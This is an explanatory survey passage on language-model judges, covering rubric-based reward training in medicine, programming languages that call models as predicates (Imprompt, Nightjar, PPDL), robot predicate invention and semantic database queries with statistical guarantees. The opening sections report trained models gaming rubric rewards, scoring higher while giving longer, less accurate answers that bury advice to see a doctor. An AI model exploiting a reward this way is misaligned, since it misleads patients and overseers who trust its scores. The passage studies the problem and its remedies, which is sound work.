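Even a perfect judge can only check what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three checkers to compare the original model with the medical model trained by the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's replies scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

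The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward things a reply should contain. Such criteria carried 90% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration was trained only once.

The weighted sum adds to the problem, because a reply can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's HealthBench score under question-specific rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians'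 criteria. One of these was that the reply should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

The effect depends on the task. The same kind of training lowered comparable scores by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue but raised them by 16 in writing, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

### Which remedies work?

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported option. It cut the share of wrong credits by more than half and kept that share from rising during training. It also reduced the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.3 points to 1.0. But a stronger judge can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Using one is expensive too, because a judge has to score every reply in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

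Another approach changes how the program combines the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it, so the weighted sum became partly a set of "and" conditions. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the replies or changing the weights made almost no difference. A judge that read the whole rubric and gave one rating did about as well as the groups (36.7), so strict "and" conditions aren't essential. The improvement seems to come from not letting any criterion earn credit entirely on its own.

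Rubrics can be improved before training. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a bad reply that meets every criterion, confirm that the reply is bad, and revise the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, because the same model does all three steps, a defect that it can't recognise will stay in the rubric.

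*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. In science, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, so the method reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies did worse than making no change.

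Developers can use checks outside the reward to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no other judge. They give the model the rubric, let it write replies, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those replies without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, further training is probably no longer helping. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores. But because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

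People could detect that problem, but these medical studies left almost all of the final judging to language models. The experts who worked with Mahmoud and colleagues graded replies by GPT-4 models, not by the trained model, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* a language model applied the physicians' criteria. If doctors shared the checkers' 78% preference for the original model, having them make just 50 blind comparisons would almost certainly reveal the decline. Developers should keep the doctors' verdicts out of the reward, because a model trained on them could learn to exploit the doctors' mistakes too.

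## How does ordinary code call a model for a fuzzy test?

Most of the programs so far add up answers or follow a tree. Ordinary code can also loop, call functions, store results and do arithmetic, and a programmer can put a model call anywhere in it. Two systems made this idea well known. Binder, from 2022, has a language model translate a question about a table into a database query or Python program in which some steps call a model. ViperGPT, from 2023, does the same for questions about pictures. To work out how many muffins each child in a picture can have, it writes Python code that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

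In both systems, a model writes a new program for each question. Newer languages let a person write a program once and run it on many inputs, which justifies working out in advance what the program can and can't do.

### Asking, casting and branching

Wu, Yang and Murali (2026), in *Imprompt*, define a small language for such programs. Their main example decides whether a use of copyrighted material is fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Slightly shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

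```
let transformative = reason "Is {work} highly transformative?" as Bool
if transformative {
    let impact = reason "Assess the commercial impact of {work}."
    let negligible = reason "Is {impact} negligible for the owner?" as Bool
    if negligible { say "Likely Fair Use." }
    else          { say "Borderline Case." }
} else {
    let parody = reason "Is {work} clearly parody or critique?" as Bool
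    if !parody {
        get why: Dyn from "Unlikely Fair Use, because {why}."
        say why
    }
}
```

The command `reason` sends a text to the model and returns the reply. Adding `as Bool` *casts* the reply, meaning it converts the reply to a value of a particular type, here true or false, so the next line can branch on it. The command `get` has the model fill a gap in a sentence, `Dyn` stands for any text, and `say` produces output.

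Three of the model calls are verbal predicates, but the call about commercial impact returns free text, which the program inserts into the next question. The answer to "Is the impact negligible?" therefore depends on both the work and what the model wrote about its impact.

A reader can find a mistake in this program without running it. One of its four paths, for works that aren't transformative but are clearly parodies, ends without a verdict. The English rule that Wu and colleagues started from has the same gap. Under that rule, works that aren't transformative are unlikely to be fair use "unless" they are parody or critique, but there is no verdict for those that are. The gap is easy to spot in code, where it appears as an `if` without an `else`, but most people would miss it in prose.

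### What do the types guarantee?

In Imprompt, a type is a set of permitted strings. `Bool` contains "true" and "false", `Dyn` contains every string, and programmers can define their own types, such as a list of parts of speech. The software enforces a type by *constrained decoding*. Before the model produces each piece of text, the software rules out every piece that can't lead to a permitted string.

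Limiting a judge to `Bool` prevents refusals and unusable text, which Claude Sonnet often returned in *JudgeSense*, so the program always gets a value it can use. But a refusal can be informative. A model that would have replied that it can't read the complaint's language now has to output "true" or "false".

Types also catch some mistakes before the program runs. If the programmer forgets `as Bool` in the first line, the type checker reports an error at the `if`. However, the type checker accepts almost any cast. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking what day of the week it is and casting the answer to `Bool`, which passes the check and yields a meaningless true or false. The type determines the form of an answer, but the program cannot check whether the answer is right.

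The types of the parts also determine a constraint on the whole output. An `if` permits whatever either branch permits, and two outputs in a row permit any combination of what each permits. Wu and colleagues prove that output decoded under this constraint always satisfies it. The complaint sorter, for example, could output only "escalate", "review" or "close". But the constraint doesn't restrict the fair-use program, because one branch outputs `why`, which may be any text. Replacing that line with a fixed phrase would limit the output to three verdicts.

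### One prompt or many steps?

An Imprompt program can run in two quite different ways, depending on the compiler. The *baseline* compiler turns the whole program into one long prompt, with tags that mark each condition and branch, and the model replies once. The *stepwise* compiler keeps the program outside the model and sends the model one question at a time. For each test, it accepts only "true" or "false", stores the answer in a variable and lets ordinary code choose the branch before sending the next question.

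The choice of compiler affects what we can prove about a program. With the stepwise compiler, we can prove from the program text that a work judged not transformative never comes out as "Likely Fair Use", because that verdict appears only in the other branch. The baseline compiler leaves the branching to the model, which may follow the wrong branch. The constraint on the output doesn't prevent this error, since it permits "Likely Fair Use" for every work. The proof that the complaint sorter never closes a claim of more than 500 would fail for the same reason if a model received the whole program as a prompt.

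Wu and colleagues regard both compilers as approximations of a single intended meaning, like two optimisation settings for the same code. They leave open how to make this idea precise, so for now, a programmer has to know which compiler will run an Imprompt program to know what the program does.

### A test on tax law

Wu and colleagues compared the compilers on 276 cases from SARA, a set of legal test cases based on the US tax code. The cases cover nine sections of the tax code, and each one gives some facts about a taxpayer, a yes/no question and the correct answer. The sections refer to each other, and a program can express these references as function calls. For example, section 151 allows an extra exemption for a dependent "as defined in section 152", so the function for section 151 calls a function for section 152. The complete encoding has 114 functions.

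The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, all small and from 2024. For the "plain text" column, the model received the statute, the facts and the question, but no program.

| Model | Stepwise | One prompt | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.4% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 59.4% | 54.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Majority vote of the three | 59.1% | 54.3% | 52.9% |

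Stepwise execution scored highest in every row, but all the scores are low. Random guessing would get about 138 of the 276 cases right, give or take 16. The majority vote got 163 right with stepwise execution, 150 with one prompt and 146 with plain text, so only the stepwise result is clearly better than chance. Its lead of 13 cases over the single prompt could be luck.

The last step also limits what the study can show about code. In 166 cases, the function's true or false was the final answer. In the other 110, the function returned something else, often an amount of money, and the same model converted it into a yes or no. That conversion could require comparing two amounts, which ordinary code does perfectly but small language models don't.

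The difference in token use is larger. Stepwise execution used about 350 tokens per case, compared with 1,200 to 1,500 for the single prompt, and finished sooner. Many short calls can use fewer tokens than one long call because the single prompt has to contain every function the program might need, while the stepwise version sends only the questions on the path the program takes.

The results varied more on a second set of 67 tests, which involved tasks such as extracting names and tagging parts of speech. With Phi, accuracy rose from 38.8% with plain instructions to 79.1% with stepwise execution. With the larger Gemma, it fell from 74.6% to 70.1%. On a task that required wrapping each sentence of a text in formatting tags, Phi passed 94.4% of the tests with stepwise execution. Gemma passed only 27.8% that way, compared with 77.8% from plain instructions. Each task had at most 18 tests, so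 the figures for individual tasks are rough, but splitting a task into steps clearly doesn't help every model. Current models follow long instructions far better than these three. That probably narrows the gap in accuracy, but it doesn't change what the stepwise version lets people prove.

### Why can "A and B" differ from "B and A"?

In Imprompt's stepwise mode, "A and B" can give a different result from "B and A". The two are equivalent in logic, and also in ordinary code as long as evaluating A doesn't change anything that B depends on. But in stepwise mode, Imprompt adds every question to a shared *context*, the text that the model reads, and never removes anything. The model has therefore read question A when it answers B, and this may change its answer.

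Suppose the complaint about the kettle that "could have scalded my son" has to pass two tests, that it reports an injury and that the incident really happened. The probabilities in this example are invented. If the injury question comes first, the model answers yes with probability 0.5. After a yes, it answers yes to the second question with probability 0.8, so the complaint passes both tests with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the question about whether the incident happened comes first, the model answers yes with probability 0.3. It then answers yes to the injury question with probability 0.9, so the complaint passes both tests with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

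For two ordinary uncertain events, the two products must be equal, because both are the probability that A and B are true together. A language model's probabilities need not follow this rule, because each product corresponds to a different conversation. Even if both orders give the same result, they leave different text in the context, which can affect every later question in the program. Wu and colleagues derive this effect from their definition of the language and don't measure how often it occurs.

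The obvious remedy is to start each call with a fresh context that contains only the question and the input, so earlier questions can't affect the answer. In the example, the complaint then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in either order. The program can also run both calls at once, reuse a stored answer, or skip the second call when the first returns "no". Database systems that reorder their filters to save money rely on the order not affecting the result. The core of Imprompt has no command for clearing the context, though Wu and colleagues suggest adding one.

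Even when each question gets a fresh context, the answers can contradict each other. The model may accept in one call that a complaint reports an injury and in another that nobody was hurt. A fresh context also leaves out information that a question may need. For example, "Is the injury hypothetical?" refers to an injury that the previous question established. The fair-use program handles this by inserting the stored text about commercial impact into the next question, which makes the dependence visible to anyone reading the code.

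### Prompts that change the program's variables

So far, the model has only returned values, and the code has controlled how they are used. In Nightjar, the system described in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, a prompt can also read and change the program's variables and jump out of a loop.

One example program keeps a record of which scientific papers cite which others, and users type requests in English. The prompt instructs the model to carry out the user's request, update the record, store a reply, and leave the loop if the user wants to stop. To do this, the model sends small requests to the Python program, such as looking up a variable or adding an entry to a list. The system carries out each one and returns the result to the model.

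In the usual design, the programmer converts the record to text, sends it to the model, gets a complete new record back and converts that into Python data. On a record of 25 papers and six requests, Nightjar passed 83% of the tests and a conventional program 33%. The conventional program had the model rewrite the entire record after each change, which creates many chances for mistakes, while Nightjar changed only the relevant entry. A more careful programmer could have avoided the full rewrite by requesting only the change. Nightjar also took longer, 77 seconds against 31. Across all the tasks in the study, Nightjar programs were 4–19% more accurate than conventional ones and had 39.6% fewer lines of code. Their running time ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 times that of the conventional versions.

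The missing lines matter for checking the program because, in the conventional version, they determine exactly what a model's reply can affect. In the complaint sorter, each reply sets one truth value, so the proof about claims over 500 doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If a Nightjar prompt could reach the variable `amount_claimed`, the model might change 900 to 90, which would close the complaint. A proof would have to rule out that change, which can't be done from the program text alone.

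### Running the program many times

Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, treat each model call as a random draw, so that a program has a range of possible results instead of one. Their language adds a single command, `factor`, which scores a run while it is in progress. The system runs the program several times and weights each result by the scores of the runs that produced it:

P(*v*) = (sum of *wᵢ* over runs that return *v*) / (sum of *wᵢ* over all runs)

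where *wᵢ* is the weight of run *i*, the product of its scores. A judge model can supply a score in the form of a soft answer, like those that McInerney and colleagues used for clinical notes. Suppose three runs return one result and the judge gives each a score of 0.01, while a fourth run returns another result and scores 0.9. The first result then gets a probability of 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, although it won the vote three to one.

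Mandel and colleagues show this with the task of writing a function for the *n*th centred hexagonal number, the tenth of which is 271. Four of five runs returned 1 + 3*n*(*n* + 1), one of them in a different form, which gives 331 for the tenth number. The other run returned the correct formula, 1 + 3*n*(*n* − 1), and the system gave it a probability of 0.99988.

That probability mostly reflects the judge's confidence, because the scores came from a language model's opinion of the plan behind each program and from a tool that looks for suspicious code. A judge that was confidently wrong would have produced an equally high probability for a wrong formula. In this case, the program could have run each function on 10 and checked that the result was 271. PPDL allows such a test to give a failing run a weight of zero. It is better to use an exact check where one exists and keep the judge for questions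 that have none.

### Predicates for a robot

Robots need fuzzy tests because they have to act on camera images. Liang and colleagues' system describes a scene with many tests, one of which checks whether the robot is holding a block.

A *planner* is an ordinary search program that starts from the list of predicates that are currently true. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, picking up a block requires an open gripper, and afterwards the robot is holding the block and the gripper is no longer open. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that changes the current list into one that includes the goal.

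Some predicates need no model call because code can compute them from others. For example, a block is on a plate if it rests directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. Another function counts the blocks on two plates and compares the counts. These functions are exact, but they pass on any errors in their inputs. If the judge fails to detect that the bottom block of a three-block tower rests directly on the plate, the count omits all three blocks.

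The robot starts with almost no predicates and invents the rest. A vision-language model compares situations where an action worked with ones where it failed, or pictures from before and after an action, and writes Python functions that might explain the difference. It also combines existing predicates into new ones. The system then searches for a small set of predicates that predicts which actions will succeed, and the robot uses that set to attempt its training tasks. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds, it had kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates and no plan failed.

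The table gives the share of new tasks the robot solved in simulation. These tasks had more objects than the training tasks. In the last column, predicates could use only numbers such as positions and angles, and could not call a model or build on other predicates.

| Task | Invented predicates | Predicates designed by people | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover marked areas with blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
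| Build towers | 96% | 94% | 7% |
| Cover areas, with some blocks too heavy to lift | 97% | 100% | 46% |
| Make coffee and fill cups | 65% | 99% | 68% |
| Balance two plates to switch on a machine | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The invented predicates did about as well as the human ones on every task except coffee, where they did no better than numbers alone. The comparison with the last column doesn't isolate the benefit of the vision-language model, because the balancing task also needs predicates that count other predicates.

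The researchers adjusted the tasks to work around the vision-language model's errors. Heavy and light blocks were originally meant to be metal and wood. The system proposed the sensible predicates "is metal" and "is wood", but the model couldn't reliably tell the materials apart in the simulated images, so the researchers changed the blocks' colours until it could. In the coffee task, the model couldn't tell whether the jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate ready-made. The success rates therefore apply to scenes that this model could interpret. Liang and colleagues expect fewer such errors with real photographs, which are closer to the model's training data.

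To reduce errors, the system gives the vision-language model the previous picture, the last action and the predicate's previous value along with the current picture. This helps when the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug, since a successful "pick up" just before makes it likely that the robot is holding the jug. But as with a shared context in Imprompt, earlier events can affect the answer, so two identical pictures can get different answers, and a wrong answer can make the next one more likely to be wrong.

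### How wrong answers spoil plans

A planner needs many predicates to be right at the same time. If a scene involves 20 facts and the judge gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it gets the whole scene right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Some mistakes do no harm because the plan doesn't depend on them. Others make the robot reach for a cup it is already holding, or cause the planner to find no solution when one exists.

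*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) describes a robot system in which every predicate is a phrase that GPT-5 evaluates from images. The system starts with no predicates. It adds one only when an action succeeded once and failed another time, although it should have worked both times according to the current predicates, or when a successful and a failed attempt seem to have had the same effect. GPT-5 compares the two attempts and proposes a predicate that tells them apart. The system keeps the predicate only if it also improves predictions for the other recorded attempts.

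Yang and colleagues tested it in a simulated kitchen on 20 easy tasks, 20 hard ones and 10 that the planner should recognise as impossible.

| Source of the predicates | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| None: a model picks each action directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
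| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The simulator's built-in predicates always had the correct truth values, but the planner solved only 22% of the hard tasks with them because they couldn't express that nothing is on top of an object. The planner therefore kept trying to pull ingredients from the bottom of a stack. A high score in the table's last column doesn't necessarily mean that the robot learned well. In the last row, the robot learned so little from random exploration that it judged nearly everything impossible, so it was right about all ten impossible tasks.

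SkillWrapper can also have too many predicates. In the kitchen, it invented one for whether an item was on the cutting board. This split the recorded attempts into groups so small that coincidences looked like requirements. More predicates also require more answers from the judge, which creates more chances for error.

On a real robot arm, the system recognised only 47% of impossible tasks using an expert's predicates and rules, compared with 67% using SkillWrapper's. The tests were small, with five impossible tasks and three runs, and the tasks differed from those in the simulation. Yang and colleagues say misread images were a common cause of failure. They also suggest that a model may apply predicates more reliably when it has worded them itself, which would explain why the expert's predicates did worse.

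### What does the guarantee for robot plans assume?

In their work on SkillWrapper, Yang and colleagues call a learned model of a robot's actions *correct* if it exactly captures when each action works and which states count as success. They prove that planning with a correct model is *sound*, meaning every plan turns out as predicted, and *complete*, meaning the planner finds a plan whenever one exists. The soundness result does not cover cases where the model predicts two different effects for the same action in the same state.

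They also prove that, once the system has resolved all the conflicts it looks for, its model agrees with every recorded attempt. This holds even if the judge is wrong, because the model only has to fit the truth values the judge supplied.

For new attempts, they prove that the error rate approaches zero as the robot explores more. In its simplest form, the theorem states that after *K* rounds of exploration

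P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − |*H*| e^(−*K*ε)

where |*H*| is the number of different models the system could have learned. The idea is that a model with an error rate above ε is unlikely to survive many rounds without a visible mistake, and multiplying by |*H*| allows for every such model having its own chance to survive.

The theorem assumes that actions always have the same result in the same state, that the robot can see whether an action succeeded, and that every predicate's truth value is correct. Like BC-LLM's theorem, it therefore assumes that the judge is reliable. The error rate applies to situations the robot encounters during its own exploration, which may differ from those in a user's kitchen.

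The theorem's numbers are also far from practical. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the size of |*H*|, which comes to more than 3⁴⁸⁶⁰ for the simulated kitchen, with nine predicates, five actions, up to three rules per action and six objects. At that size, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 10% only after more than 53,000 rounds of exploration. Counting several nearly independent attempts per round would lower this number, but the real system learned from only a handful of rounds. The robot tests are better evidence of how well the system works.

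### Training the judge on the robot's own data

In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that judges which rely only on a prompt are too fragile for cluttered scenes. They use a language model to guess how each action should change each predicate. For example, putting a toy in a box should make "in the box" true. They use these guesses to label recorded demonstrations, then train a small network to recognise the predicate from the images. If the network can't fit the labels, the guess was probably wrong, and the language model revises it.

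In simulation and on real robots, this method succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompts alone. It also learned three to four times faster than methods that start without a language model's guesses.

A small network with fixed weights is easier to keep stable than a commercial model that its vendor may replace, but the network's predicates are no longer really verbal. The network has learned whatever distinguishes the images before and after the action. If the robot's arm always moved left after packing a toy, the network might have learned to recognise the arm's position. "In the box" is only the name of the network's output, and renaming it changes nothing. A prompted judge receives the words as input, so changing them can change its answer.

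## What can be guaranteed for a database query whose filters are in words?

A database query describes the rows a user wants and leaves the software to find them. The software can usually choose among many *plans*, or ways of finding the rows, and it picks the one that uses the fewest resources because they all return the same result. With a verbal predicate, each test is a call to a language model, and *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) points out that one filter on a million-row table can trigger hundreds of thousands of calls and take hours. A cheaper model could handle most of the rows, but the query might then return different ones, so users need to know how much the result can differ.

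### Operations that take a sentence

*Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) defines versions of the standard table operations that take a sentence instead of a formula. Their open-source system, LOTUS, includes the five below, among others.

| Operation | Example sentence | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | "{complaint} reports a physical injury" | Ask the model about each row |
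| Join | "{complaint} is about {product}" | Ask about every pair of rows |
| Ranking | "which {complaint} sounds more frustrated" | Compare rows two at a time |
| Grouping | "the topic of each {complaint}" | Label each row, cluster the labels, name the clusters, then assign each row to one |
| Aggregation | "summarise the {complaints}" | Summarise batches of rows, then summarise the summaries |

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, build such operations into DuckDB, an existing database engine. In their syntax, the company could count the injuries for each kettle like this:

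```
SELECT c.product, COUNT(*) AS injuries
FROM complaints AS c JOIN products AS p ON c.product = p.name
WHERE p.category = 'kettle'
  AND s'{text} reports a physical injury'
  AND s'{text} describes something that really happened'
GROUP BY c.product;
```

The condition on the category is ordinary code, so the database can apply it first and call the model only for kettles.

Sema also has a language model shorten each sentence and derive ordinary conditions from it. For example, a "valid review" can't be empty, so empty rows don't need a model call. While the query runs, Sema can reorder the filters, merge questions into one call and put several rows in one prompt. On 20 queries it was 2–4 times as fast as LOTUS, with results of similar quality. But a shorter sentence or a shared prompt can change the model's answers. Qi and colleagues note that even swapping two filters is safe only under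 restrictive conditions, such as a separate prompt for each row and temperature 0.

Commercial databases offer similar functions. Patel and colleagues cite examples from Snowflake, Databricks, Amazon and Microsoft that call a model on each row. They also report that Google based experimental operators in its BigQuery DataFrames product on an early version of their paper.

### Correct compared with what?

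An ordinary filter is correct if it returns exactly the rows that satisfy its formula. A sentence has no formula, so Patel and colleagues define the correct result by a *reference procedure*, which they call the gold algorithm. For a filter, this means asking a strong model about every row. A cheaper plan counts as correct if

P(recall ≥ γ_R and precision ≥ γ_P) ≥ 1 − δ

where γ_R and γ_P are the user's targets and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Recall and precision here count the reference procedure's rows as the correct ones, whether or not the strong model is right about them.

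The designer has to choose the reference procedure, and some choices are poor. When Patel and colleagues ranked 100 scientific articles by their relevance to a claim, comparing every pair took 4,950 calls and scored 0.768 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing all the articles with one of them, then repeating this within the part of the ranking that still mattered, took 237 calls and scored 0.771. Having the model rate each article separately took 100 calls but scored 0.457, so a guarantee relative to that procedure would have ensured agreement with a bad ranking.

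### A filter, step by step

Suppose the company wants to find the injuries among 10,000 complaints, with recall and precision of at least 0.9 and δ = 0.2.

A small model first answers the question for every complaint. The software records the probability the model gave to "true" and converts it into a rank, so a score of 0.77 means that 77% of complaints scored lower.

The strong model then answers the question for a simple random sample of 500 complaints and finds 60 injuries. LOTUS samples high-scoring rows more often and corrects for this, but the arithmetic is easier with a simple random sample.

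The software uses the sample to set a lower threshold, below which it will reject complaints without asking the strong model. It can set the threshold at the third-lowest score among the 60 injuries, say 0.77, so that two injuries fall below it. If a threshold excluded 10% of all injuries, a sample of 60 would have six below it on average, and two or fewer only about 5% of the time. That is within the 10% chance of error allowed for this threshold, which is half of δ. Allowing three injuries below would raise the chance to 14%, which is over the limit.

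The other half of δ goes to an upper threshold, above which the software accepts complaints without asking the strong model. Suppose 45 of the sampled complaints score at least 0.91, and the strong model rejects one of them. If 10% of such complaints were wrong, a sample of 45 would contain at most one wrong complaint only about 5% of the time, so 0.91 is acceptable. (Trying many possible upper thresholds requires a further correction, which this example leaves out.)

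| Score | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 or more | 900 | Accept |
| 0.77 to 0.91 | 1,400 | Ask the strong model |
| Below 0.77 | 7,700 | Reject |

The strong model has already answered for about 70 of the middle group, so it needs 500 + 1,330 = 1,830 calls instead of 10,000. If the small model costs a fifteenth as much per call, the total cost equals that of about 2,500 calls to the strong model, a quarter of the cost of using the strong model for everything. The plan keeps 58 of the 60 sampled injuries, or 97%. The company asked for only 90%, but with a sample this small, the plan has to keep more than 90% of the sampled injuries to establish that it keeps 90% overall.

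Patel and colleagues tested this kind of filter on 1,000 factual claims from the FEVER dataset. They used Llama 3 70B as the strong model and Llama 3 8B as the small one, with targets of 0.9 and an allowed failure probability δ of 0.2. The optimised program classified 91.0% of claims correctly and ran 1.7 times faster than the program that always used the strong model, which classified 91.2% correctly. An earlier hand-written program scored 80.9%. In another test, they ran the filter 50 times with a much weaker small model, and it missed its targets less often than δ allowed.

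The savings are larger for joins. Matching 250 medical articles to a list of about 24,000 drug reactions would take 6.1 million calls and an estimated 25 days. LOTUS needed 5,644 calls and 39 minutes. It had the model predict the reactions in each article, then used embeddings to find similar entries in the list. Nobody ran the reference procedure on this task, so how closely the plan's results match it is unknown.

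### When matches are rare

The method needs enough matches in its sample. If the sample contained only five injuries, a threshold that excluded 10% of all injuries would have a 59% chance of excluding none of the five (0.9⁵). To bring this chance below 10%, the sample must contain at least 22 injuries (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). With fewer than 22, the software can't safely reject any complaint without running the strong model on it.

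Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*. If a table has few matches, no method with a fixed budget of calls to the strong model can both guarantee a recall target and achieve high precision.

The BARGAIN paper also criticises SUPG, the 2020 method from which LOTUS takes its threshold statistics. SUPG uses a normal approximation, which becomes reliable only as the sample grows. For example, if a plan finds all ten matches in a sample, the simplest normal formula gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty, although a plan with a recall of 75% would find all ten about 6% of the time. In some of the paper's tests, SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs when the user had allowed it to miss in 10%. BARGAIN instead uses bounds that hold for any sample size. The 50 test runs of LOTUS therefore show only that the approximation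 kept failures within the permitted rate on one task. It may not do so on others.

*PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for queries with rare matches. One query looks for images that show a given airline's logo, and only 5 of 230,400 pairs match. A random sample of 10% would miss all five 59% of the time. PROBE instead ranks the rows with an inexpensive model and searches near any matches it finds. It trains a small classifier on the strong model's answers, adjusts the scores of similar rows together, and sends more rows to the strong model when the expected improvement justifies the cost.

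The comparison used 14 queries from two existing benchmarks, SemBench and LRO-Bench. F1 here measures agreement with human labels, and both columns are geometric means.

| System | F1 | Rows sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model on every row | 0.797 | 100% |
| PROBE | 0.762 | 12.8% |
| LOTUS, targets of 0.9 | 0.485 | 54.6% |
| BARGAIN, accuracy target of 0.9 | 0.473 | 25.6% |

LOTUS guarantees agreement with the strong model, not with people, so a low F1 against human labels doesn't by itself show that the guarantee failed. But on one query with two matches among 266 pairs, the strong model agreed completely with the human labels and LOTUS's average F1 was at most 0.67, so LOTUS also fell well short of the strong model there. BARGAIN did badly mainly because the researchers gave it an accuracy target. When matches are rare, a plan can be over 90% accurate by rejecting every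 row.

PROBE itself promises no minimum quality. The user sets how much quality matters relative to cost, and the system estimates the best compromise.

### Dividing the permission to fail

The filter gave each threshold half of δ because of a simple inequality, the *union bound*. For any two failures A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

If *m* thresholds each fail with probability at most δ/*m*, then by the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The failures don't have to be independent, which matters because the same model may cause all of them.

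A query with two filters has four thresholds, so splitting δ = 0.2 equally gives each a failure probability of 0.05. In the example, leaving two of the 60 injuries below the lower threshold had a 5.3% chance of error, which is slightly over that limit. The threshold therefore has to drop to the second-lowest score among the injuries, which sends more complaints to the strong model. With ten filters, each threshold gets 0.01, and the lower threshold can't leave any sampled injury below it. In LOTUS, the user can set a target and a failure probability for each operation, or set them for the whole program and let the software divide them.

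The union bound ensures that all the filters meet their targets together, but the query's final result can still be poor. If two filters each have a recall of 0.95 and their errors are independent, the query keeps 0.95² ≈ 90% of the right rows. If the errors are not independent, it can keep far fewer. Suppose 1,000 complaints report an injury and 100 of these also mention a child. An injury filter that misses exactly those 100 has a recall of 0.9, but a query for injuries involving children returns none of them.

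Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems*, measured the problem by splitting each query's targets evenly among its operations and using LOTUS's optimiser. The user allowed a 5% chance of missing each target, but 7.6% of queries missed the recall target and 7.1% the precision target. Their own system, Stretto, runs the same 100 sampled rows through all the operations and compares only the final results with the reference procedure's. If the plan returns TP of the reference rows and misses FN, Stretto describes its uncertainty about recall by the distribution

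Beta(1 + TP, 1 + FN)

and accepts the plan if at least 95% of this distribution lies above the target. Stretto met its targets overall and ran 1.6 times faster than the LOTUS optimiser. Its 95% is a degree of belief, calculated by assuming at the start that every value of recall was equally likely. It isn't the share of repeated runs that would succeed.

### Why joins can magnify errors

*When Plans Change Answers* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that wants to contact everyone who bought a product with a review reporting a battery fire. A cheap model rejects one of five reviews because it gives that review only a 0.3 probability of reporting a fire. The reviewed product has 100 orders, so if the review does report a fire, the retailer would miss 100 customers. The filter's expected recall is 0.88 over reviews but 0.58 over orders. Checking that one review with a perfectly accurate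 strong model would raise expected recall over orders to 0.998.

Kim also proves that if every answer depends only on the text and never varies, all plans for the same query return the same rows, as they do with ordinary code. When thresholds are fitted to a sample, answers also depend on which rows the filter receives, so different plans can return different rows. The software samples reviews if the filter runs before the join, but orders if it runs afterwards, which gives more weight to reviews of popular products. In Kim's simulations, filtering before the join met targets of 0.9 in 62% of cases and filtering afterwards in 96%, but filtering afterwards cost about 80 times as much because the software asked about the same reviews repeatedly. Kim designed the simulated data to make this effect visible, so real differences may be smaller.

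*Navigating Runtime Dynamism in Semantic Query Serving* (2026) allows only plan changes that preserve the result, but its definition of "the same result" ignores random variation in the model's answers.

### Agreement with a model is not truth

Even a plan that always agrees with the strong model makes the same mistakes. In the fact-checking test, the program that used the strong model for every claim was wrong about 9% of the claims. On three other queries that Zhao and colleagues tested, where matches were common, running the strong model on every row gave an F1 of only 0.62 to 0.77 against human labels. Their strong model was Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, and the best current models would probably do better.

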